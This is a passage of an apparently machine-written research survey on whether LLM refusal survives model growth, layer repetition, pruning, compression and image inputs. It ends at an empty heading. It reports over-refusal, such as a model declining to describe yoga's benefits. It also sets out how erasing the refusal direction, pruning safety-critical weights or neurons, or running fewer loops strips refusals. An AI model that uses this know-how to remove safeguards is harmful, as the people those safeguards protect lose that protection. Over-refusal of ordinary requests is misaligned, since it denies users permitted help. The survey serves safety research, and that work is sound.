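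Reordering and rescaling a model's weights is a weak protection against merging by someone who has the public base model. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that this person can use the base model to work out how to undo the reordering and rescaling. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* and raised the accuracy of merged image classifiers from 5.49% to 66.39%, compared with 67.23% for unprotected ones.

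### The missing experiment on growth and refusal

None of the growth studies named so far reports refusal rates before growth, just after it, and again after training on an ordinary task. Sun and colleagues measured safety before and after, but they trained the new experts to be safe. These studies therefore don't show whether an enlarged chat model keeps its refusals while it learns a task such as summarising medical records.

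To test whether refusals survive further training, a researcher could start with a chat model that refuses reliably, enlarge one copy by duplicating its MLPs and another by adding zero-output layers, and confirm that the original and both copies give the same next-token probabilities. The researcher would then train all three on the same harmless task. Each enlarged model would need two runs, one with every weight trainable and one with the original weights frozen.

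The experiment would also need an unenlarged model with the same number of trainable weights as the frozen versions. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* compared an enlarged model with an ordinary one whose weights were all trainable. The enlarged model had only 60% as many trainable weights, so the paper's main comparison doesn't separate the effect of growth from the effect of training fewer weights.

The researcher should compare the models at equal scores on the new task, not after equal numbers of training steps. Otherwise a model might keep its refusals only because it had learned less. Each comparison would measure harmful compliance, with and without jailbreaks, and over-refusal. The test set would have to be fairly large, because with 400 harmful requests and a compliance rate near 10%, chance alone can easily put two equally safe models four percentage points apart. Repeating the training with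 different random seeds would show how much of any remaining gap was due to chance.

### Inputs the original network never received

A vision-language model has an encoder that turns a picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes together with the text. The original text model never received such vectors, so no proof of exact growth covers its response to them.

Adding a blank image to a request can change how often a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The image clearly changed the readiness to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings, increasing it in ten and reducing it in seven. In one version of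 LLaVA-1.5-7B, refusal of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. In Qwen3-VL-2B, refusal of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%.

The researchers wanted to know whether the image made models worse at recognising harmful requests or only more or less willing to refuse in general. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. They calculated

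$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

The separation $d'$ is larger when refusals better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold $c$ is higher when the model refuses less overall. For the LLaVA model, the blank image raised $c$ from 0.25 to 1.10 but left $d'$ at about 1.1. The model distinguished the two kinds of request about as well as before, but it refused far fewer of both.

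In most settings, an ordinary photograph had about the same effect as the blank image. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed the comparison. In most models the image came after the request, and tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the image could not have changed how the model represented the request. In MiMo-VL-7B, the image lowered refusal of harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%. When the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the image, refusal rose to 96.0%.

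These tests compare the same finished model with and without an image, so they don't show how much the underlying text model's refusal rate fell when its developers added the encoder and trained the two together. But they mean that a developer who tests a vision-language model only on text may misjudge how often it refuses users who attach pictures.

Models can also refuse less often when asked for a new kind of output. Some vision-language models can answer by marking a point or drawing a box on an image, which a robot or another program can act on. Gatys and Palaskar (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they asked for a written answer or a mark on the image. Across five models, the average refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for marks, depending on the subject of the request. Safety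 instructions in the system prompt did not close the gap, but further training of two of the models greatly improved their refusals.

Refusal of requests with images still seems to rely largely on what the language model learned from text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) identified an average of 88 neurons per model (less than 0.01% of the total) that support refusal of text requests. In tests of ten models, disabling these neurons was the only intervention that consistently and substantially reduced refusal across all image conditions. Disabling neurons identified from images had no systematic effect.

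Context compression shows the effect of a new input more clearly, because the language model's own weights can stay the same. A separate encoder turns a long text into a smaller number of vectors, which the language model reads in place of the words. Developers train the encoder to preserve the meaning of the text, but not whatever prompts the model to refuse. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) passed entire harmful requests through such encoders. The refusal rate fell from 96.15% to 36.54% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 62.82% to 10.9% in one version of Mistral-7B, and from 97.44% to 85.9% in Llama 2.

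This was a stress test, because systems of this kind usually compress a long document and leave the user's request as ordinary text. The judge also labelled replies only as refusals or non-refusals, so a confused reply would count as a failure to refuse. But some of the failures were real, as the published examples include a fluent answer about how to blackmail someone.

To find out why refusals fell, Nguyen and Lin trained a linear classifier on the residual stream to detect when a model was about to refuse a text request. The classifier's signal was strongly positive for harmful requests that the model had refused as text, but it turned negative in both Llama 2 and Mistral when those requests were compressed. Llama 2 still refused 85.9% of the compressed requests, so a classifier trained on text may be unreliable on compressed inputs, and its signal can't fully explain the drop in refusals.

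A correction to the compressed vectors brought back many of the refusals. The researchers measured how the vectors changed, on average, when a request came with a note saying it violated safety guidelines. They then added this change to the vectors of new inputs, mainly those that a second classifier marked as harmful. At a moderate strength, the correction raised Mistral's refusal rate on one public set of harmful requests from 20.38% to 67.31%, compared with 62.69% for uncompressed text. On a harder set, it raised the rate from 16.5% to 39.5%, compared with 57.5% for uncompressed text. The correction changed none of Mistral's weights, so the model must have kept much of its ability to refuse even when compressed requests failed to trigger it.

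## Where in a network does refusal sit?

Researchers have found small parts of chat models that matter a great deal for refusal and very little for ordinary tasks. An edit that damages those parts can make a model unsafe without changing its benchmark scores. Researchers don't fully agree on where the parts are.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream just after each instruction, where the model is about to start its reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

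$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_\ell(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x_\ell(t)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ the set of harmless ones, and $x_\ell(t)$ the stream entering layer $\ell$ at a fixed position after instruction $t$. The researchers calculated this difference for every layer and several positions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. They call its direction the refusal direction.

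Suppose the stream had only two entries and averaged (5, 2) on harmful instructions and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction lies along the first entry. Erasing the direction sets that entry to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. To test whether refusal needs the direction, they erased it at every layer and token while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before, but now often gave unsafe answers. The researchers then added the direction at one layer while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, to test whether it is enough to cause refusal. The models began to refuse these requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially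 harmful".

Permanently editing a model's weights can have exactly the same effect as erasing the refusal direction while the model runs. In Qwen 7B, such an edit raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 7.0% to 79.2%. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the rate from zero to only 22.6% when the model was given its standard safety instructions, but without those instructions the edited model complied with 79.9% of requests.

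These tests show that the direction can control refusal, but not that it is the only direction that can. *Minionese* (2026) describes two later findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from the direction for refusing, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

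*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals made because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions resembled each other most. However, steering a model with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Erasing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

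### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave early evidence that some weights matter for refusal but not for general ability. They estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusing but not for following instructions. Removing them raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests changed little.

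The researchers measured compliance by phrase matching, which also counts gibberish as compliance. But a model producing gibberish would probably have done much worse on the general tests, so most of the effect is likely to be real.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, 3% is about 200 million weights. These are the weights that refusal uses but ordinary tasks can do without. Refusal also needs other weights, because a model must understand a request before it can refuse it. Freezing the 3% during later fine-tuning protected refusal only against small changes, perhaps because the model learned to bypass them when answering harmful requests.

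The ability to write a harmful answer seems to depend on different weights from refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters) sharply reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks. Removing a random set of similar weights did not. The weights they identified from malware requests also affected hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

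The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer. The edit also made the models worse at following instructions and more likely to refuse harmless questions about money.

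After pruning, a model may have a low harmful compliance rate because it can no longer write a usable harmful answer, not because it still refuses.

### Layers and components

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for refusal by transplanting weights. They took a model without safety training and replaced some of its weights with those of a safety-trained model of the same design. One pair used a Qwen design with 28 layers and the other a Llama design with 32. The test requests were ones that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered:

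| Weights transplanted | Qwen pair: refusals out of 100 | Llama pair: refusals out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | 61 | 21 |
| All attention | 8 | 5 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 18 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 0 |

In both pairs, transplanting the MLPs transferred far more refusals than transplanting attention did. But the MLPs hold far more weights (about seven times as many in this Qwen design), so the gap may partly reflect how much of the network the researchers replaced. Transplanting the MLPs also transferred over-refusal. In the Qwen pair, the model with transplanted MLPs refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, while the model with transplanted attention refused 2.

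The researchers then transplanted the MLPs in blocks of four layers, at each step adding the block that increased refusals most. They ran this search six times, once for each combination of two pairs and three sets of requests. Layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) came first in all six searches. In two of them, several blocks tied on refusals, and the researchers broke the tie by counting other kinds of safe answer.

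Layers 8 to 11 were also far from enough by themselves, producing only 13 refusals out of 100 in the Qwen pair. The blocks' effects did not simply add up, since six blocks produced 64 refusals and all seven produced 61. The effect of removing or copying several layers is therefore hard to predict from the effect of each one alone.

### More than one refusal circuit

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched for "refusal circuits", small sets of MLP neurons that can produce a refusal when all the other MLP neurons are off. It used three models that had only been pretrained, which already refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests. In each model, a circuit containing less than 1% of the neurons refused every harmful request by itself. The test used only harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything would score just as well.

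Removing the circuit gives stronger evidence. In Llama-3-8B, it raised harmful compliance from 48.4% to 91.2%, while removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B to refuse and searched again at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous circuit. They measured overlap as the share of neurons in either circuit that belonged to both. Overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% at the start of training to 78% after 20 checkpoints. Starting each search from the previous circuit probably inflated these figures.

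Independent searches of a single checkpoint found circuits that could each produce refusals without the others, though they shared only 26% of their neurons on average. The model may still stop refusing if it loses one of these circuits, because the search favoured circuits whose removal made the rest of the model comply, and so may have picked out neurons that the others also needed.

### Where the studies disagree

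The parts identified in these studies differ greatly in size, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Wei and colleagues counted individual weights, while Yu and colleagues counted neurons. Orgad and colleagues found a much smaller set, but it supports writing harmful answers rather than refusing. The choice of unit can't explain all the disagreements.

Transplant experiments suggest that refusal sits in the MLPs, but Yu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which disabling a few attention heads was enough to remove it. Both findings could be right, because refusal takes several steps, such as recognising the harm and choosing how to begin the reply, and breaking any necessary step can stop it. A component can therefore be necessary for refusal even if transplanting it would not make another model refuse.

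The studies also differ in how they found refusal to be distributed across layers. Orgad and colleagues traced it to a short run of consecutive layers. But in the transplants, many blocks contributed, with the first half of the network mattering more in one pair and the second half in the other.

Researchers disagree about whether safety can be separated from general ability. Wei and colleagues isolated components of the weight matrices that served safety but not ordinary tasks, about 2.5% of the total. Orgad and colleagues cite later work by Ponkshe and colleagues that found no cleanly separable safety components. A developer who wants to protect refusal during compression therefore has no established set of weights to keep.

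### The first few words

Refusal also depends heavily on how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers. The next-token probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

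A pretrained model can give far fewer harmful replies when its replies start with a refusal. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when they started the chat models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

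Qi and colleagues trace this pattern to the training data and rewards. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

A small change to the first token's probability can change the whole reply. Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request can start with either a refusing or a complying token, and the refusing one has a probability of 98%. If pruning lowers the refusing token's logit by 2 relative to the other, that probability falls to 87%, and the share of replies that start by complying rises from 2% to 13%. A test that averages over thousands of tokens of ordinary text could easily miss this change.

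### Training refusal to be less fragile

The way developers train models seems to be part of why refusal is concentrated in a few places. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, and it became more robust to several kinds of jailbreak. Other researchers have tried to spread refusal over more of the network by switching off, during training, the neurons most associated with it, so the model has to learn to refuse without them.

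Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, switched these neurons off gradually while they trained four models to prefer safe replies. They switched the neurons back on at the end. They then attacked each model by finding and removing the neurons that now seemed most important for refusal, and separately by erasing the refusal direction. The scores for these two attacks run from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The last column gives average harmful compliance across ten ways of rewording harmful requests:

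| Model | After neuron removal | After erasing the direction | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

Extra safety training can't explain most of the improvement. In Gemma, the same training reduced the neuron-removal score only to 0.52 with every neuron left on, and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off.

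The side effects were moderate. Llama-3-8B lost 3.7 points on a set of science questions, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 3.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. All four models gained between 9 and 14 points on TruthfulQA. Over-refusal rose only in Gemma, from 2% to 4%, but the training data included 150 harmless requests from the same collection as the 100 test requests, which probably helped keep over-refusal low.

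In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched the neurons off only while the model learned to refuse harmful requests. For harmless requests, they left every neuron on and trained the model to match the original model's answers. They then searched again for neurons to remove, and tested ten models on 313 harmful requests. The original models gave between 80 and 279 harmful answers, and the retrained ones gave between 1 and 44.

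The choice of neurons also mattered. A small Qwen model gave 2 harmful answers after this training, compared with 209 when the researchers switched off random neurons during training. The researchers also had to train the model to match the original's answers to harmless requests. Without that step, the Qwen model gave no harmful answers, but 73 of its 100 replies to school mathematics problems contained refusal phrases.

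The effect on ability varied between models. Gemma-7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 33.2% to 26.5%, while some Qwen models improved. In a retrained Llama model with one billion parameters, removing 5% of the neurons produced only 18 harmful answers, and about a third of its replies were not valid text. Removing 10% left no valid replies, so an attacker would have to destroy most of this model's usefulness to get rid of its refusals.

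The largest model in either study has about 14 billion parameters. Both studies tested attacks that deliberately target refusal, and neither reports what happens after ordinary compression or merging. Spreading refusal over more neurons should also help refusal survive compression and merging, but nobody has shown this.

Yu and colleagues took the opposite approach and confined safety training to one refusal circuit. In Llama-3-8B, this gave a harmful compliance rate of 5.7% and an over-refusal rate of 1.6%, compared with 17.0% and 18.8% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. These results are good for an unaltered model, but later pruning could do more harm if the training makes refusal depend more heavily on that circuit.

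### Predictions for altered models

If refusal depends on a small share of the weights, modest random damage should leave it mostly intact. Suppose 3% of a model's weights are used only for refusal. Deleting a random 3% of all weights would remove only about 3% of those, while a targeted deletion of the same size could remove all of them. Heavier random damage would harm refusal, but it would also harm general ability, so the problem should show up on ordinary benchmarks.

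Wanda and similar pruning methods score how much each weight matters on the calibration data and remove those with the lowest scores. If that data contains no harmful requests, weights that serve only refusal will tend to score low, and the method may remove them early. Refusal would then weaken while benchmark results stayed high. Adding harmful requests with refusals to the calibration data should help preserve refusal. A similar risk arises in mixture-of-experts models if refusal depends on a few experts that the router stops using.

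Predictions about whole layers are less certain. Removing or copying layers around a third of the way through a model may be especially likely to disrupt refusal, but this guess is based mainly on two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

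## What happens when layers are stacked or repeated?

The exact methods for adding layers start each new layer with an output of zero. Layer stacking instead copies layers with their weights intact, so each copy changes the residual stream immediately. Suppose the stream is a single number and one layer adds half of what it receives. The layer turns 4 into 6, and a copy placed after it turns 6 into 9. The later layers learned to work with values near 6 but now receive 9, so the deeper model may not refuse what the original refused.

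### Stacking as a head start for training

The South Korean company Upstage built SOLAR 10.7B in 2023 using a form of stacking called depth up-scaling. It took two copies of a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined them into a 48-layer model. The original model's 16 middle layers appear twice, and at the join, a copy of layer 9 receives the output of layer 24 instead of layer 8. Upstage then trained the joined model on more text before training it to follow instructions. Because this chat training came after the stacking, SOLAR can't show whether refusals survive stacking.

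Developers can also stack a whole model partway through pretraining. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) describes a model with 400 million parameters that the researchers trained on 10 billion tokens, enlarged to 1.1 billion parameters in eight ways and trained on 97.5 billion more. They then calculated how much extra computation a model of the same size needed to reach the same loss from scratch:

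| Source of the new weights | Added layers | Added width |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of existing weights | 49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned combinations of existing weights | 48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros, so that the additions have no effect at first | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random numbers, masked at first | −25.7% | −13.8% |

A negative figure means growing the model took more computation than starting from scratch. Copying the whole stack of layers gave the best result, and it also worked at a larger scale. A stacked model with 7 billion parameters needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss an ordinary one reached after 300 billion. But repeating only the first half of a six-layer model gave worse results than training from scratch.

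The researchers also tested whether preserving the function helps. They took a widening method that they call strictly function-preserving and mixed 20% random noise into the new weights. After 40 billion tokens of training, the noisy version's average benchmark accuracy was 0.41 points higher. But the paper's appendix shows that this widening method cannot preserve the output of RMSNorm, the normalisation step in these models. The experiment therefore compared two inexact methods and provides little evidence about exact preservation.

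*Landscape-Aware Growing* (Karp, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that a model's loss just after growth can be misleading. The researchers enlarged a 12-layer BERT model to 16 layers in 30 ways and trained each version for another 100,000 steps. Versions with a lower loss just after growth tended to have a higher final loss (a correlation of −0.51). After only 5,000 steps, the ranking had nearly settled (a correlation of 0.98 with the final loss). None of the 30 methods preserved the original model's loss exactly, although some came very close.

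These findings are about training speed, and preserving a model's behaviour can still matter for safety. Both studies enlarged models that had only been pretrained, so there were no trained refusals to lose, and both judged the models after long further training. Zero-output layers are better than copied ones for enlarging a finished chat model, where the aim is to keep its behaviour, perhaps with only brief training afterwards. They also seem to sacrifice little training speed, since their speed-up in the pretraining experiment was 46.6%, compared with 49.1% for stacking.

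### Inside models that grew layer by layer

Stacking during training seems to change how a model uses its layers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters by starting with a few layers and repeatedly inserting copies of the middle ones. The best grown model scored 18.6% on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8% for an ordinary model of the same final size. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge.

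The researchers then read out predictions partway through each network. On a task of tracking the values of variables, the ordinary 24-layer model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. Skipping late layers therefore harmed the grown models more. Their middle layers also formed blocks of four that the researchers could swap with less harm than in the ordinary model.

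In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), Kapl and colleagues repeated a middle block of a grown model at run time. Accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks rose to as much as twice its original level, although the model had never been trained with repeated layers.

Neither study tested refusal, but their findings bear on where to look for it. The experiments that traced refusal to layers around a third of the way through a network used ordinary models. In a depth-grown model, safety training might put refusal somewhere else or spread it across several similar blocks, so the layers that need protection may differ.

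### Repeating layers without any training

In mid-2024, the model RYS-XLarge reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. David Noel Ng made it from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B by passing each token through seven of the middle layers twice, without changing any weights (Ng, 2026, *LLM Neuroanatomy*).

The ranking combined six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. According to the model description on AlphaNeural's *RYS XLarge* page, the repetition raised the score on multi-step reasoning by 17.72% and on hard mathematics by 8.16%, but lowered the score for following instructions by 2.05%. Models learn to follow instructions at about the same stage as they learn to refuse, so repetition might also weaken other behaviour learned at that stage. The evidence for this is weak, because the fall is small and comes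 from a single model.

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng later tested a newer model with 64 layers, Qwen3.5-27B, by repeating every possible block of consecutive layers and scoring each version on 16 mathematics questions and 16 questions about people's emotions. Ng then retested 397 promising arrangements, including more complicated ones, on 120 mathematics questions and 139 emotional scenarios. Repeating simple blocks in the middle gave the best results for the computation they added. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the emotion score by 0.09 and the mathematics score by 0.02, while repeating eight layers raised them by 0.10 and 0.03.

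Ng's first report prompted Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) to run a similar scan of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, they repeated each block in turn and measured accuracy on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy the most. Accuracy collapsed when the repeated block included layers from both sides of layer 6.

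Higher scores after layers are skipped or repeated don't always mean better reasoning. Westerhoff and colleagues re-examined an earlier system that chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each question. In its original set-up, the system improved scores only by fixing the format of the model's answers, and using one fixed arrangement of layers for every question worked better.

Plain repetition usually lowers accuracy, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*. The disagreement may come largely from how the researchers chose the layers. The two scans searched a particular model for its best block, while Chen, Li and colleagues mostly applied one rule to many models. They got better results by replacing each full pass through the block with a smaller step. If $g(x)$ is the block's normal output for a stream $x$, each of $K$ passes computes

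$$x_{k+1} = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)x_k + \tfrac{1}{K}\,g(x_k)$$

In the example at the start of this section, two such steps turn 4 into 5 and then 6.25, which is much closer to the usual 6 than the 9 that plain repetition produces. A version that also blends in the ordinary output raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on MMLU-Pro by 2.64 points. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) likewise reports modest gains from repeating layers while keeping the stream close to its usual values. Smaller steps don't make every block safe to repeat, though. Repeating all 28 layers of a smaller Qwen model cut its average score from 55.5 to 27.8.

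### Why the middle layers tolerate it

A block of layers can run twice only if it can process its own output. The first layers of a language model turn tokens into a more abstract representation, and the last layers turn that representation into token predictions. If a late layer's output goes into an early layer, the early layer receives a kind of vector it was not trained to process. Middle layers refine a representation without changing its form much, so their output resembles their input.

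Ng illustrated this with a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the vectors for texts in the same language were most alike. From about layer 10 to layer 50, after Ng subtracted what all four texts had in common, the vectors for translations of the same text were most alike. Language became important again near the end. The layers Ng could usefully repeat were within the middle range.

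Four short texts are weak evidence, but Westerhoff and colleagues found a similar pattern by another method. They converted the residual stream after each layer of Qwen3-8B into next-token probabilities and compared the results. The probabilities changed sharply at layer 6, which is also where repeating layers became harmful.

This explains why a model can still work after a block is repeated, but not why its refusals should stay the same. A vector can keep its usual form while its refusal signal gets stronger or weaker.

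### Would repetition strengthen refusal or disrupt it?

The experiments above on stacking and repeating the layers of ordinary models measured loss, language, knowledge, reasoning or emotional understanding. None reports how often a chat model refused harmful requests, or how honest it was, before and after the change. There are reasons to expect that refusal could become either stronger or weaker.

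Repeating middle layers might strengthen refusal, because the refusal signal forms partly there. If a block pushes the residual stream along the refusal direction when a request is harmful, a second pass may push it further. But this could also increase over-refusal. Suppose the block adds 3 to the refusal signal for a harmful request and 1.2 for a harmless one that sounds risky, and the model refuses when the signal exceeds 2. A second pass that adds the same amounts raises the signals to 6 and 2.4, so the model refuses both requests.

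The closest evidence comes from Ouro, a family of models that pass each token through the same stack of layers four times. Unlike the models above, they trained this way from the start. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, ran Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with different numbers of passes, or loops. They removed incoherent replies before scoring safety:

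| Loops | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance rate | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% |

More loops made the model refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. The figures for one loop are the least certain because more than 60% of the replies were incoherent. With two loops, nearly all the replies to harmful requests were coherent. The two-loop model kept 89% of its accuracy in mathematics but was over five times as likely to give harmful help as it was with four loops.

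The later loops seem to turn recognition of harm into a signal that the model can act on, rather than just amplifying a finished signal. After one loop, a simple classifier could separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as after four, but the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.49 to the final one (1 means identical). Adding a refusal direction to the stream of the one-loop model raised refusal of harmful requests from 32% to 91%, and of harmless ones from 49% to 69%.

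An ordinary model has already formed this signal in a single pass, so repeating a block might turn the stream past the direction that later layers respond to. Tests that run Ouro for more loops than it used in training are therefore more relevant. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports that harmful answers became less common with more loops, in tests of up to eight. However, the tests counted only harmful answers, so they can't distinguish better refusal from over-refusal or broken text. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that extra loops within the normal four reduced harmful answers to plain requests but could increase them under jailbreaks.

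Repeating a block could disrupt a model through its effect on the layers that follow. To show the problem, Chen, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network with a two-number stream. Its average error was 0.015 normally, 2.88 when they ran the middle block twice and 335 when they ran it eight times. Repetition disrupts a large model much less, but refusal can depend on a small difference in the probability of the first word, so a shift too small to affect a mathematics score might still change whether the model refuses.

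A researcher could test both expectations on one chat model by repeating a middle block and comparing the stream just after it with the stream after a single pass. Each stream has a component along the refusal direction and a remainder. The researcher would swap these parts and measure refusal in four versions:

| Refusal component from | Remainder from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | One pass | The original model |
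| Two passes | Two passes | The model with a repeated block |
| Two passes | One pass | Isolates the change in the refusal signal |
| One pass | Two passes | Isolates all other changes |

If repetition strengthens the refusal signal, the model should refuse more harmful requests when only the refusal component comes from two passes. If repetition disrupts the later layers, the model should refuse fewer when only the remainder comes from two passes. Both effects could occur in the same model, and which is stronger might depend on which block is repeated, so the researcher should run the test at several depths.

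The researcher would also need to measure over-refusal and incoherent replies, with and without jailbreaks. Azizi and colleagues used one measure that avoids the problem of broken text because it doesn't require the model to generate any. It compares the probability of a standard refusal with that of a sentence that begins to comply. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave a higher probability to the complying sentence for 40.5% of harmful requests with four loops and 77.0% with one loop. The figure for harmless requests hardly changed.

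A before-and-after comparison would take even less work. Ng has published four versions of Qwen3.5-27B with between one and eight repeated layers, so anyone with suitable hardware could give the same harmful and harmless requests to these versions and the original.

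## Does pruning weaken refusal?

Pruning makes a network smaller or faster by removing weights or whole components. When developers remove about half of a chat model's weights, the model usually refuses fewer harmful requests. Lighter pruning has sometimes made models refuse more often, at least when the requests were jailbreaks. The outcome depends on how firmly the model refused before pruning, how much the developer removes and in what pattern, and which texts the developer uses to decide what to remove.

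### Choosing what to remove

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. It ignores what the weights act on, although a small weight can matter a great deal if its input is large. Wanda's score takes the input into account:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures how large that input was across the calibration data.

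Suppose a unit has two inputs and the developer wants to remove one of its weights. The first weight is 0.8 and its input is typically 0.5 in size. The second weight is 0.3 and its input is typically 4 in size. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight because it is smaller. Wanda multiplies each weight by the size of its input, which gives scores of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it removes the first. On typical text this is the better choice, because the unit loses only 0.4 of its total of 1.6.

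Now suppose the first input signals danger and rises to 6 when a request is harmful. The missing weight would then have contributed 4.8. If half the calibration data had been harmful requests, the input's typical size would have been about 4.3 and the weight's score about 3.4, so Wanda would have kept it.

*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta et al., 2024) sorts pruning methods by the unit they remove. Unstructured pruning removes single weights anywhere in a matrix, leaving scattered zeros that most software still stores and multiplies. When von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B this way, the file stayed at 15 gigabytes and the model ran only 2% faster. Semi-structured pruning removes weights in a regular pattern that some hardware can exploit. The common 2:4 pattern, which sets two of every four consecutive weights to zero, made the same model 72% faster. Structured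 pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. It shrinks the model on any hardware but does more damage, so developers usually retrain the model afterwards.

One form of retraining is distillation, in which the smaller network learns to reproduce the original's outputs. NVIDIA made its Minitron models by removing about half of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters, either by deleting layers or by narrowing them, and then distilling on roughly 94 billion tokens. Low-Rank Clone compresses the weight matrices instead of deleting parts, and distils on about 20 billion tokens.

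### Seven methods on two models

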